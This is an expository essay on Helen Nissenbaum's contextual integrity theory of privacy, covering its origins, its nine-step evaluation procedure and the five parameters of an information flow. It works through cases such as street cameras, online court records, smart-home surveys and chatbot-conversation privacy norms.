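# Contextual Integrity: Judging Privacy Violations and Deciding When a Broken Norm Is Wrong

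## The problem the framework answers and its procedure in outline

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, has developed since the late 1990s. Its central claim is that people have privacy when information about them travels as the norms of the relevant part of social life require. Patients expect a doctor to send a test result to a specialist, but they would object if it reached their employer or an advertiser. The result is equally sensitive in each case, but who receives it and on what terms differ.

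Nissenbaum also gives a procedure for judging new practices, such as a shop's loyalty card or a city's cameras. The evaluator compares the practice's flow of information with the established norms of the setting, notes any departure, and decides whether the departure is morally acceptable. According to Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak's *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (2024), researchers have used the theory to analyse legal doctrine, design computer systems and measure people's privacy preferences.

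### Older accounts of privacy and the problem of public places

Many people equate privacy with secrecy, meaning that others don't know things about them. Scholars have more often defined it as control. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, the American lawyers whose 1890 article began the legal debate, defended each person's right to decide how far to share their thoughts, sentiments and emotions with others. The legal philosopher Charles Fried called privacy "the control we have over information about ourselves". The legal scholar Ruth Gavison instead defined it as a limit on other people's access to a person, whether through information, attention or physical closeness. The computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov presents these last three definitions to his students in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as background to Nissenbaum's work. A burglar who reads someone's diary violates privacy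 under all of these definitions.

They do less well with Lotus Marketplace: Households. In April 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM that would give marketers the name, address, marital status, age, household income and buying habits of about 120 million people in the United States. Some 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies cancelled the product in January 1991. Their executives admitted no wrongdoing and said they had planned to use only information from the public domain, none of it sensitive or intimate.

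The older accounts of privacy do not easily explain what the executives did wrong. The database contained few secrets, nobody had entered a home or opened a letter to fill it, and the people listed in it had given out most of the facts themselves, to shops, lenders and public registries. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, called this the problem of privacy in public and asked why philosophers had either missed it or denied that it existed.

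Part of Nissenbaum's explanation is the habit of dividing the world into public and private realms. If privacy belongs to the private realm, a violation of privacy in the street sounds like a contradiction. William Parent, a philosopher she criticises, held that nobody could call information private "without glaring paradox" once it appeared in a public record. Another part is an argument that seemed unanswerable. If you walk downtown in a red sweater, you cannot ask passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, because their freedom to look and talk outweighs your slight interest in so trivial a fact. Even Jeffrey Reiman, who thought privacy essential to forming a self, conceded that it includes no right "never to be seen even on a crowded street". American courts reasoned similarly. The Supreme Court decided that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in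 rubbish they leave out for collection, and an appeals court applied the same reasoning to documents that a man had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide.

Her remaining explanation is that the problem was new. Before cheap storage and networked databases, people could count on near-anonymity in public because whatever one stranger noticed stayed in that stranger's memory and soon faded. Nissenbaum imagines a man out in public on 4 April 1997. One passer-by sees that he is tall and blond and wears a blue polo shirt. Another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a schoolteacher, and a fourth spots him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of them has intruded on him. But someone who combines the four observations in one database knows more than any of the observers did and can infer things that nobody saw. A restricted-access account of privacy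 gives no grounds for objecting to this, because combining the observations involves no further observation of the man.

Defenders of the control account have a better reply. They can say that shoppers let other shoppers see into their trolleys but never agreed to let a broker compile and sell records of the contents, so they have lost control. Nissenbaum came close to saying this in 1998, when she distinguished exposing something to observation from giving up control over it, and cited patents and copyright as laws that separate the two. The control account does have trouble with compelled disclosure. If privacy is simply control, then every tax return and every answer a court compels from a witness is a loss of privacy that some competing interest must excuse. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, an essay that shares its title with her later book, treats the subject's control as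 one of many conditions that a flow of information may have to meet.

In 1998 Nissenbaum replaced these accounts with an observation about ordinary judgement. People tell doctors intimate things without any sense of loss, but resent it when a shop clerk asks for a name and address before accepting cash, as clerks at the electronics chain Radio Shack then did. Their reactions depend more on whether the information suits the occasion than on how sensitive it is. Where people respect the norms that govern this, she wrote, contextual integrity is maintained. Her evidence then was slight, consisting of letters of protest, newspaper stories and an opinion poll. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) cites two large survey experiments that she ran with Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics. In these, people's judgements of a practice varied with who sent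 the information, who received it, what it was about and the terms on which it was passed on.

The theory also offered an explanation of what is wrong with pooling data. A database like the one Lotus planned almost always takes information from the setting where people gave it and uses it in another, as when a list broker buys records of supermarket purchases to sell magazine subscriptions. Nissenbaum also objected that a profile can expose a person far more deeply than its separate entries, and that it gives its owner a way to target and manipulate that person.

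Nissenbaum saw at once that if the norms are only current customs, people may get used to surveillance until nothing counts as a violation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had reasoned in roughly this way when she agreed that police could look into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet, because the public flies at that height often enough that nobody can expect to go unseen from there. Nissenbaum, who credits the information scholar Philip Agre with pressing the point on her, answered that at least some norms must protect something of value to individuals or to society, whatever people are used to. In her 1998 paper she mostly asserts this, and the second half of the later procedure is largely an attempt to justify it.

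### From Walzer's spheres to the 2010 book

In 1998 Nissenbaum admitted that she had no ready theory of the settings her norms belonged to, and for the next version she drew on Michael Walzer's political philosophy. Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* that a society distributes many kinds of goods, including money, public office, education and medical care, and that each forms a sphere with its own proper principle of distribution. Care should go to the sick and office to the qualified. He worries less about inequality inside one sphere than about people using an advantage in one sphere to gain power over another, as when the rich buy political office. He calls this tyranny. Nissenbaum applied the idea to information in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), arguing that disclosing a fact under the rules of one sphere does not make it available in all the others. She concluded that public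 surveillance is an injustice and even a form of tyranny.

Nissenbaum borrows from Walzer the idea that social life is a set of distinct domains. By 2019 she was listing him beside the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher John Searle as writers who share this idea, and she declined to commit herself to any of them. Someone who rejects Walzer's views on the distribution of wealth can therefore still use her procedure.

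The 2004 article had two kinds of norm, which Michael Zimmer (2005) illustrates with friendship in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting. They are loose between friends, who tell each other almost anything. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. They are strict between friends, and a friend who repeats what you said breaks one. Nissenbaum later merged the two, after attempts to put the theory into formal logic showed that the type of information and the terms of its transfer play equivalent roles in a single kind of norm.

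The full theory appeared in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context: Technology, Policy, and the Integrity of Social Life*. In extracts posted online by Internet2, an American university networking consortium, she describes the right to privacy as a right to live in a world where our expectations about the flow of personal information are mostly met. She also concedes there that the theory as she had stated it up to that point was "inherently conservative", since it marked every departure from existing practice as a problem. The book addresses this with a procedure for evaluating departures.

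### Terms and theses

A *context* is a structured area of social life with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Health care, for example, has roles such as patient and nurse, activities such as examining and prescribing, and the purpose of making people well. A context differs from a place because one place can belong to several contexts. Kumar and colleagues point out that a teaching hospital belongs to both education and health care.

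An *informational norm* is a rule, written or unwritten, about which information may pass between whom and on what terms. When a friend tells you about a troubled marriage, the norm is that you do not tell anyone else. An *established norm*, which Nissenbaum calls "entrenched", is one that has settled in its context, such as the norm in democratic elections that officials do not learn how any particular citizen voted.

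*Contextual ends* are the purposes and values that a context serves, such as learning in schools. Nissenbaum explains their importance by imagining a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital but describes only who does what. The audience could not make sense of the report without knowing that hospitals are meant to relieve illness. In 2019 she called ends the most important feature of a context and also the most disputed, since people who agree that medicine should cure disease still argue over whether prevention should come before cure.

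Nissenbaum condenses the theory into four theses, each building on the one before. Thesis 1 is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. There is no presumption in favour of withholding information. A landlord who asks about a tenant's finances, or a voter who looks up a representative's voting record, does not reduce anyone's privacy, because those flows are appropriate. Officials and companies that talk of trading privacy for security or convenience assume that privacy means stopping the flow, and on that assumption privacy will nearly always have to give way to something useful.

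Thesis 2 is that a flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to contextual norms, or at least does not contravene them. This conflicts with "notice and choice", the approach familiar from websites, under which any practice is acceptable as long as the company announces it and the user may refuse. Thesis 3 is that a complete statement of a norm specifies five parameters: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes.

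Under Thesis 4, whether a norm is justified depends on the interests of the people it affects, on ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and on the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum allows that a reader may accept only the first three theses. That reader would have a careful way to detect departures from custom but could not tell good ones from bad.

### The nine steps

The 2010 book turns all this into a procedure, which Nissenbaum calls a decision heuristic. In slightly shortened form it runs:

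1. Describe the new practice in terms of information flows.
2. Identify the context at a familiar level ("health care"), and any narrower context inside it that may matter.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the established norms that apply and mark where the practice departs from them.
6. Make a prima facie assessment of whether the practice breaks those norms.
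7. Evaluate the moral and political effects: harms, threats to freedom and autonomy, changes in power, justice, equality and democracy.
8. Evaluate the effects on the ends of the context, and reconsider what step 7 turned up in their light.
9. Recommend for or against the practice.

Kumar and colleagues draw the line between description and prescription after step 5. Step 6 involves some of both. Comparing a practice with a norm is factual work, but reporting a prima facie violation is also a provisional judgement, since the practice now counts as wrong unless the evaluation overturns that verdict. The moral argument itself starts at step 7. The list contains no scale for weighing one consideration against another, so two careful people can agree on everything up to step 6 and disagree afterwards.

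Nissenbaum and Yan Shvartzshnaider, a computer scientist who works on the theory, regroup the steps into five stages in their online glossary, *Privacy in Context*. The analyst identifies the context, describes the flow by its five parameters, identifies the norms, compares the flow with them, and evaluates the practice if the comparison calls for it. The evaluation now considers, in order, effects on the people concerned, broader moral and political principles, and contextual ends. The old step 7 combined the first two. The recommendation no longer has its own stage.

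When compared with the norms, a flow may conform to them, breach one, or fall into a gap that none covers, which the glossary calls a lacuna. Zimmer (2018) had already given incomplete norms as a ground for finding a possible violation at step 6 of his restatement of the nine steps. By the wording of Thesis 2, a flow that no norm covers would count as appropriate because it breaches nothing. In the glossary, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider send such a flow on to evaluation instead.

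The analysis ends if an information flow conforms to existing norms, so a practice that follows a bad norm is never evaluated, even though norms are open to criticism under Thesis 4.

Kumar and colleagues found that researchers who study how people use computers mostly apply the descriptive half of the theory, typically through surveys, and seldom go on to the evaluation. Such a study can show that a flow of information departs from what people expect, but not whether the departure is wrong. A priest who repeats a confession to a third party departs from expectations, and so does a doctor who reports a patient's infectious disease to the health authorities. Nissenbaum accepts the doctor's departure from strict confidentiality because it serves the ends of health care.

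## Describing the information flow

The first step is to describe a practice as one or more flows of information, each with a subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver that lets the bank obtain their credit report from Equifax. The applicant is the subject, Equifax is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The type of information is the set of fields in a credit report, and the transmission principle is "with the subject's signed waiver".

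An analyst can check a description by fitting it into a single question. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* provide a pattern: is it acceptable for a professor to share a student's poor attendance record with the department chair without the student's consent? The question has a slot for each parameter, so an analyst who cannot fill one needs to find out more about the flow.

Most practices involve several flows. The wearer of a fitness tracker sends step counts to the manufacturer and may also show them to a doctor, while the manufacturer may disclose them to an insurer. The wearer is both subject and sender in the first two flows but only the subject in the last. It can also be unclear who the subject is. Kumar and colleagues analyzed this example using interviews with 54 people, two of whom pointed out that someone could strap the tracker to a dog or lend it to a child. Conversations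 with AI systems raise a similar difficulty, because anyone the user writes about also becomes a subject. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) treats a company's referral of such conversations to the state as a series of stages, because the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle change along the way.

### Why a missing parameter spoils the result

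"The hospital passed the patient's diagnosis to an insurer" lacks a transmission principle. The patient may have asked the hospital to do it so that the insurer would pay for treatment, a court may have ordered it, or the hospital may have sold the data. Readers guess which principle applies, and so they disagree about the practice without noticing that they have different practices in mind. Nissenbaum draws this lesson from her surveys with Martin.

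Researchers sometimes leave out parameters. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models and found that seven specified all five parameters. Mireshghallah and colleagues used only three, in sentences of the form "Information about your health is collected by your employer in order to set premiums". A reader can't tell from this whether the employer asked the worker, bought the data or got it from a doctor. Martin and Nissenbaum had devised the short form to keep a survey readable, and warned that a full version needs all five.

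Nissenbaum allows some shortcuts. In health care, one can usually assume that the subject is the patient, and the designer of an app for friends might make the subject's consent the only transmission principle. These assumptions can fail. For example, a genetic test also reveals information about the patient's brothers and sisters, and an app for friends may later admit advertisers.

An analyst who looks at only one parameter can also miss what people object to. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered about its users, critics complained that the firm had bypassed the users' consent. Nissenbaum points out that the critics were also angry about who had received the data.

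### Actors by role

The entries for subject, sender and recipient name roles, such as physician, employer or friend, because norms depend on the roles people are acting in. A doctor may ask how much you drink during an appointment, but has no special claim to an answer at a neighbour's party.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes scenarios in which people ask a shopper for their home address. In one, a fellow shopper asks while the two are comparing laptops. In another, that fellow shopper works for a courier firm but is not arranging a delivery. After the purchase, a member of the shop's marketing team asks, and then the delivery team does. Only the delivery team should get the address. The courier's job doesn't justify the request because the courier is acting as a fellow shopper at the time.

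Organisations and AI agents hold roles too. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that researchers sometimes enter an AI agent as the sender without giving the capacity in which it acts. An agent that books an appointment on a patient's behalf has a different role from one that a clinic uses to screen patients, even if both run on the same model.

The type of information is also described in terms of the context, such as symptoms and medications in health care or grades in education. "Public" and "private" are too coarse to serve as types, and raw sensor data may have no clear meaning to record as a type.

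### Transmission principles

Nissenbaum compares the transmission principle to a sluicegate, which can let information through or hold it back. Extracts from her 2010 book that Internet2 posted include these:

- Confidentiality forbids the recipient to pass the information on, as when a client talks to a lawyer.
- Reciprocity means that information goes both ways, as when two friends tell each other their troubles.
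- Consent requires the subject's permission.
- Notice requires only that the subject knows. A sign reading "cameras in operation" gives notice to people who may have no practical way to refuse.
- Need limits the flow to what the recipient must know, as when a pharmacist asks what other medicines you take.
- Entitlement gives the recipient a right to the information, such as a parent's right to a young child's school report.
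- Compulsion obliges someone to disclose, as with a tax return.
- Sale lets information pass to whoever pays, as when a magazine sells its list of subscribers.

Principles can contain further conditions. Consent may have to come from a parent or guardian. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant for certain searches, and a judge must authorise the warrant on the basis of probable cause. Nissenbaum quotes an American health privacy rule under which patients may see their psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves. The psychiatrist controls this flow even though the patient is both its subject and its recipient.

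People rarely state these conditions outright. Kumar and colleagues searched their interviews for remarks that meant "this information flow is fine if...". One person would share fitness data if the doctor "specifically needs it for my care", which is a principle of need. Another would give it to an insurer only in return for a benefit such as lower premiums, which is a principle of exchange.

The list of possible transmission principles is open-ended, so analysts can treat almost anything as one. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) objects that too much of the theory's power depends on how the analyst elicits the principle, and proposes more specialised frameworks to guide the choice in particular fields. The objection is fair, and disagreement over where purpose belongs illustrates it. A clinic might use a blood test to treat a patient or to recruit that patient for a paid drug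 trial. Some researchers treat this difference as part of the transmission principle, while Kumar and colleagues treat purpose as part of the context. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. She was thinking of company takeovers, which can give a buyer data that the two firms could not otherwise have exchanged freely.

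### A neighbour at a window and a street camera

Defenders of street cameras argue that people in the street are already visible to anyone who passes. Nissenbaum answers that cameras change at least one parameter, because people can no longer see who sees them. A full comparison shows other changes too.

| Parameter | Neighbour at a window | Street camera |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | People in the street | The same people |
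| Sender | The same people, by being in view | The same people, by being in view |
| Recipient | One neighbour | The camera's operator, and anyone who obtains the footage |
| Type of information | A glimpse of who went by | Dated images of everyone who went by |
| Transmission principle | Reciprocal: they can see the neighbour | One-way: they cannot see who is watching |

The result depends on which neighbour the analyst has in mind. Someone who watches the street from behind a net curtain has no reciprocal relation with the people being watched either, though many people would think that neighbour a snoop. Restoring reciprocity would not reverse every change in the flow. Some people propose a "transparent society" in which everyone can watch everyone else, but a camera feed open to all would have far more recipients. Nissenbaum also objects that information is more effective in the hands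 of the strong than of the weak.

*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) summarises a 2021 British case in which Mary Fairhurst complained that her neighbour's Ring cameras were capturing images and sound from her property. The court agreed with her. The judge accepted that the cameras were there for security but found their coverage excessive, noting that they could pick up sound from as far as 20 metres away. The recipient was still the person next door, but the type of information now included conversations that nobody at a window would normally hear.

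### Court records on paper and online

American courts have long presumed that anyone may read their records. When courts began putting files on the internet, supporters could say that nothing had changed because the records were already public.

| Parameter | Paper file in a courthouse | The same file online |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Parties, witnesses and victims | The same people |
| Sender | A court clerk | The court's website, then any site that copies the file |
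| Recipient | Someone who comes to the courthouse | Anyone with an internet connection |
| Type of information | The contents of one file | The same contents, open to searching and combining |
| Transmission principle | On request, in person | At once, without facing anyone |

Hood and Nissenbaum (2013), in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, use the phrase "practical obscurity" to describe old court files, which were open to all but hard to search and copy. In 2005 Maryland's highest court ordered that information available on paper at courthouses also be available electronically. *Electronic Access to Court Records* (2007) recounts how prosecutors and victims' advocates protested that this would make it easier to intimidate witnesses. Patricia Jessamy, the chief prosecutor in Baltimore, stressed how different it was to have to go to a courthouse and deal with someone face to face.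 Bailey and Burkell (2017) likewise argue that unrestricted online access removes the inconvenience of fetching paper records and the personal accountability that came with it.

Existing rules did not anticipate every way electronic court documents can accidentally disclose personal information. *The Open Courts Principle, Litigant Privacy, and Electronic Court Records* argues that such disclosures damage the access to justice that digital files were meant to promote. New senders also circulate these records, and according to *Crime Data, the Internet, and Free Speech*, there is growing evidence that the records circulate with errors or dismissed charges.

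Supporters of online access can reply that the trip to the courthouse was only a by-product of paper records and that no rule ever required it. The comparison cannot settle whether the trip was part of the norm or merely a nuisance, but it does suggest what courts could adjust besides opening or sealing a whole file. NEFAC's *Online Access to State Court Records* reports that some US states restrict the recipients by limiting online access to groups such as lawyers and litigants. Others restrict the types of information by keeping files on matters such as domestic abuse or guardianship offline. Hood and Nissenbaum propose tagging parts of each record so that software can apply different rules to each part.

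### The shopping cart

Nissenbaum rejects a similar argument, that you have no complaint when a data broker gathers facts about your shopping cart because other shoppers can already see into it. She replies that ten people each seeing your cart once is not the same, for privacy, as one party recording it all ten times. The recipient is a company instead of a fellow shopper, the type of information is a purchase history instead of one day's groceries, and the company can store or sell what a shopper would only glance at.

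A purchase history may also support inferences. The American retailer Target analysed customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. An analyst who enters only "purchases" as the type of information will miss that the store now holds information about pregnancy. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for the inferred fact still apply, even if the store obtained the purchase records legitimately.

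### Common mistakes

privaci.info's *CI Washing Bingo* is a web page of misuses of the theory. Several of them spoil the description itself.

- Treating privacy as secrecy. Researchers do this when they count every disclosure of a sensitive fact as a "leak", which would include a patient telling an ambulance crew about a heart condition.
- Treating privacy as collecting or sharing less data. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise work in which an AI agent protects privacy by sharing as little as possible with third parties. In the scenarios about the shopper's address, a rule of always withholding would leave the delivery team without it. Small amounts of data can also do great damage, as when an employer learns the result of one HIV test.
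- Calling anonymity a transmission principle. Kumar and colleagues do this themselves, on the strength of an interviewee who hoped that insurers "wouldn't track me directly". The web page rejects it because anonymity describes what the data contains, namely no identifiers, and so belongs under the type of information. This is more than a quibble about filing. An analyst who writes "anonymously" in the last slot has still not explained whether the data moved by consent, under legal compulsion or through a sale.
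- Reading "context" as a place or a platform. A platform can serve several contexts just as a teaching hospital does. A social network may carry a message to a friend and an application to a landlord on the same afternoon.
- Letting a company define the context by its business model. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies respect the context in which consumers provide their data. AT&T wanted firms to be free to describe their uses in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". Nissenbaum objects that if a company's own aims define the context, its practices will always fit.

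A correct description of an information flow does not show whether a change to it is wrong. Suppose a hospital used to send test results to a family doctor, who told the patient, and now posts them to the patient's online account. The sender, the recipient and the terms of the transfer have all changed, as they did with court records, yet many patients would call it an improvement. Nissenbaum notes that new flows often replace poor ones that became established only because older technology allowed nothing better. Some changes do not depart from a norm at all. When a new doctor takes over a ward, for example, a different person reads the charts, but in the same role. An analyst needs to know what the norm required to tell which changes depart from it.

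## Finding the norm that applies

An evaluator has to choose a context, at the familiar level that step 2 calls for, before determining what a norm requires. Some contexts have detailed, explicit rules. Nissenbaum's examples, in the extracts that Internet2 posted, are polling stations, courtrooms and church services. In other contexts, the evaluator has to work out the norm from several kinds of evidence, which may conflict.

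### Choosing the context

People do many unrelated things on the internet, so Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that it is not a context of its own. Someone who moves money through a bank's website is still banking and expects the same discretion as at the counter. But the website produces records that the counter never did, such as the customer's network address and the pages they clicked. American regulators did not have these records in mind when they wrote the financial privacy rules, but Nissenbaum thinks banks should protect them to the same standard as other financial information.

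A new business can belong to an existing context. Amazon had no physical shop when it started selling books online, yet customers could see that it was a bookshop. Nissenbaum compares it to the Moravian Book Shop in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1745. She also takes account of what companies call themselves. If a company tells the public that its site is a university, a church or a medical centre, users can fairly expect it to behave like one. This differs from letting the company define the context by its own aims, as AT&T wanted, because by using the name in public the company commits itself to standards it did not write.

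How a company makes its money is a worse guide to which norm applies. Private doctors charge their patients and still owe them confidentiality. Nissenbaum draws on the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that professionals who sell their services are still bound by the standards of their profession. The same reasoning applies to search engines funded by advertising. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in an early paper that advertising gives a search engine mixed incentives, and they wanted a competitive search engine "in the academic realm". They evidently thought that a search engine could be good or bad at its job regardless of who paid for it.

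Evaluators can draw a context too widely or too narrowly. "The internet" is too wide to have norms of its own, while "Google Search" is so narrow that its norms are mostly the company's habits, and the company would always conform to them. When a practice exists because of a law, the law can define the context's boundary. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, studied the European Union's screening of air passengers. Airlines send booking details to a national unit, which searches them for signs of terrorism and other serious crime. The researchers took their context from the EU directive behind the screening, which covers all flights between the EU and the outside world but only selected flights within it.

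### Evidence for a norm

The obvious place to look for a norm is people's conduct, especially what they hide, apologise for or complain about. Common practice alone can mislead. American Libraries' *Toward the Post-Privacy Library?* (2015) describes a public library whose online catalogue passed searches to advertising networks, which would have received a teenager's search for books on pregnancy. Even if many libraries did the same, librarians could still regard it as a lapse.

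They could do so because their profession has written its norms down. Zimmer's *Introduction* to a journal issue on library privacy traces most of them to the American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights and its interpretations. He writes that most librarians track their users little, delete records soon and generally let people browse anonymously. A code like this is good evidence of what members of a profession expect of each other, but weaker evidence of what everyone else expects. It may also include aspirations that members do not live up to.

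Institutions have their own rules, such as a hospital's policy on who may read a chart, which show how one organisation applies a wider norm. A website's privacy policy is also an institutional rule, but the company can write it without regard to what customers expect and change it at will. Nissenbaum cites ample evidence that people don't read these policies and don't understand them when they do.

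Law often records a norm that people already accept. American rules on the confidentiality of tax returns developed over about 150 years. In 1925 the Treasury Secretary, Andrew Mellon, explained that most taxpayers report their income honestly because they know that the information stops with the government. "It is like confiding in one's lawyer," he added. The tax code barely covers the extra data that online filing creates, but an evaluator who knows Mellon's reason can infer that the tax authority should not hand that data to anyone who asks.

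Even so, statutes differ from norms, which fill gaps that legislatures leave. The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 restricts what rental shops may disclose about their customers, but in 2011 it was unclear whether the Act covered films rented from Amazon or iTunes. Nissenbaum argued that the same constraints should apply, because renting a film is the same activity online as in a shop.

Legislatures also permit things that people have not accepted. Passenger screening is lawful in the EU, but passengers are generally unaware of it, and Finnish law keeps the workings of the software secret. People cannot share an expectation about a practice they have never heard of. But Wernick and colleagues still needed the law to describe the data flow, because the EU directive determines who sends the data, who receives it and on what terms. They included the legal rules in their description and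 then asked separately whether the public accepted the flow.

A norm applies to people because of the roles they occupy, and it depends on others sharing the expectation, so one person's preference is not a norm. One patient may want doctors to keep quiet about infectious diseases, and another may be happy to post their medical records online, but neither preference changes what doctors in general may do with a patient's file. When a norm's transmission principle is consent, the patient's wishes can decide the matter, but only because the norm gives them that power.

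### Vignette surveys

To find shared expectations on a larger scale, researchers often use a factorial vignette survey. They write a short description of an information flow, leave a blank for each parameter they want to study, and list possible values for each blank. Software fills in the blanks in many combinations, and each respondent rates some of the resulting descriptions. When two descriptions differ only in the recipient, researchers can attribute a difference in their average ratings to that change. A direct question such as "How sensitive is health information?" leaves respondents to imagine the recipient.

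Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, tested how much such questions miss. They repeated the standard survey in which people rate types of information by sensitivity, and a survey by the privacy scholar Alan Westin that sorts people into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. They then gave 569 respondents vignettes that varied who received the information and how the recipient used it. Both factors strongly affected whether a use of "sensitive" information met people's expectations. Westin's categories mattered much less, and even the "unconcerned" judged, on average, that the practices in the vignettes did not meet their expectations.

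That agreement is evidence of shared norms, since people who say they do not worry about privacy objected to much the same things as people who do. Martin and Nissenbaum also offer an explanation of why people express deep concern about privacy and then sign up for loyalty cards. They argue that people adjust their behaviour to details of the situation that general survey questions leave out. Their *Privacy of Public Data* extends the argument to information that regulators class as public and therefore protect less.

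Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, tried the method on a much larger set of flows. They combined eight internet-connected household devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and thirteen transmission principles, counting "no condition" as one, to get 7,488 flows. They dropped the implausible ones, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, which left 3,840. They recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and discarded 269 who failed an attention check. The other 1,731 each rated about 80 flows on a five-point scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

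Most flows scored below zero, but when the owner had consented, average scores were positive for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. When the information was for advertising, every average was −1.24 or lower. Combinations of parameters also mattered. Respondents minded less when a refrigerator sent information about its owner's eating habits (−0.35) than when any other device did (−0.53 at best).

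The results also support the warnings about privacy policies and statutes. Respondents rated flows that the device's privacy policy permitted higher than flows with no condition, but still below zero for nearly every recipient. They rated internet service providers among the least acceptable recipients, even though Congress had just chosen, in April 2017, to overturn rules that would have limited these companies' collection and sale of customers' data.

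The respondents were younger and better educated than the US population, and the subject was always the device's owner, which leaves out children and guests. The wording was also ambiguous. One participant noted that customers can "consent" by accepting a privacy policy they have not read, and had doubts about approving of such consent. Some respondents who gave consent high scores may therefore have had in mind a more careful kind than companies usually obtain.

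Both studies predate ChatGPT. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, had 300 American ChatGPT users each judge 30 vignettes. Each vignette described someone sharing the user's conversations, and seven details varied between vignettes. Respondents found the sharing more appropriate if they had given informed consent, if the conversations were anonymous, or if someone had removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

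This is hard to reconcile with Martin and Nissenbaum's result. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to the sharing of their chats whoever receives them. Another possibility is that no norm about recipients has settled yet, so people fall back on general safeguards. The wording may also have contributed, because the three details that mattered were always in the last three sentences of the vignette, where a respondent reading the thirtieth variation could find them most easily. A null result among 300 people does not show that recipients are irrelevant. However, the survey illustrates the difference between conduct and norms. Of these respondents, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Telling a chatbot about an illness is a different flow from passing the conversation to an insurer.

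An evaluator should also hesitate to rely on some of the approval that surveys find. Wernick and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,550 Finnish adults to estimate what share of innocent passengers a screening system could wrongly flag before people thought it unjustified. For air travel, the threshold was 14.7%. The researchers note that even a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year in the EU. At 14.7%, the number would exceed 70 million. They think Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, but they also wonder how well people can take account of privacy harms to others.

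### Web searches and the public library

Some practices are too new to have norms of their own. Web search posed this problem because search companies could log every question a person typed. Nissenbaum recommends looking for a familiar activity with the same function or purpose, even if the two look different. She compares web search to consulting a library catalogue. People do both to research a subject or follow their curiosity, and liberal democracies let them do so without being watched. Many public libraries promptly delete their records so that nobody can leak, demand or sell them. She concludes that search companies should keep search histories in strict confidence and perhaps delete them.

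In *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, the philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2025) uses this case against Nissenbaum. On Nissenbaum's account, norms have authority because they developed within a context and came to serve its purposes. Prégent objects that this justification no longer holds when someone applies a library's norms to a search engine. Prégent would let an evaluator use the norms for paper lending records to judge a library that moves its records to a stand-alone computer, since the context stays the same, but would rule out comparisons across two contexts.

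The choice of comparison can also determine whether a practice seems to break a norm. Nissenbaum likened the Web to libraries because both are public repositories of knowledge. Prégent points out that newspapers, magazines, television news and the Yellow Pages are also public repositories of knowledge, and that they operate on a principle of open access. If the Web is compared to them instead, a search company that tracks its users seems to break no norm.

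The newspaper comparison fails once the flow is fully described. Newspapers make their content available to everyone, and that content is about the people in the news. A search history is about the reader, and it passes from the reader to the company. The matching flow would be a record of which articles each reader had read, and someone who bought a paper for cash at a kiosk left no such record. Filling in the parameters rules out this analogue, though it would not rule out every bad one.

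Nissenbaum can also deny that she has moved a norm between contexts. In the 2010 book, as Prégent quotes it, she placed search "in the context of the Web", which leaves her open to the objection. In 2011 she denied that the internet was a context. On that view, looking something up belongs to a context of inquiry that includes both libraries and search engines. But people also use search engines to shop, find a plumber and check up on their neighbours, and the case for applying the library's norms to those searches is weaker.

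For cases without clear precedent, Nissenbaum advises starting from the purposes of the activity and working back to a norm. Her example is a politician's website that lets citizens respond. No existing rule covers the digital traces that visitors leave, but such a site should encourage frank discussion, and people hold back when they expect monitoring. The campaign should therefore not collect the traces for its own ends. The same argument supports confidentiality for web searches without relying on the precedent of libraries. But an evaluator who argues this way is proposing a norm, and a proposed norm lacks the standing of one that people have lived with for generations.

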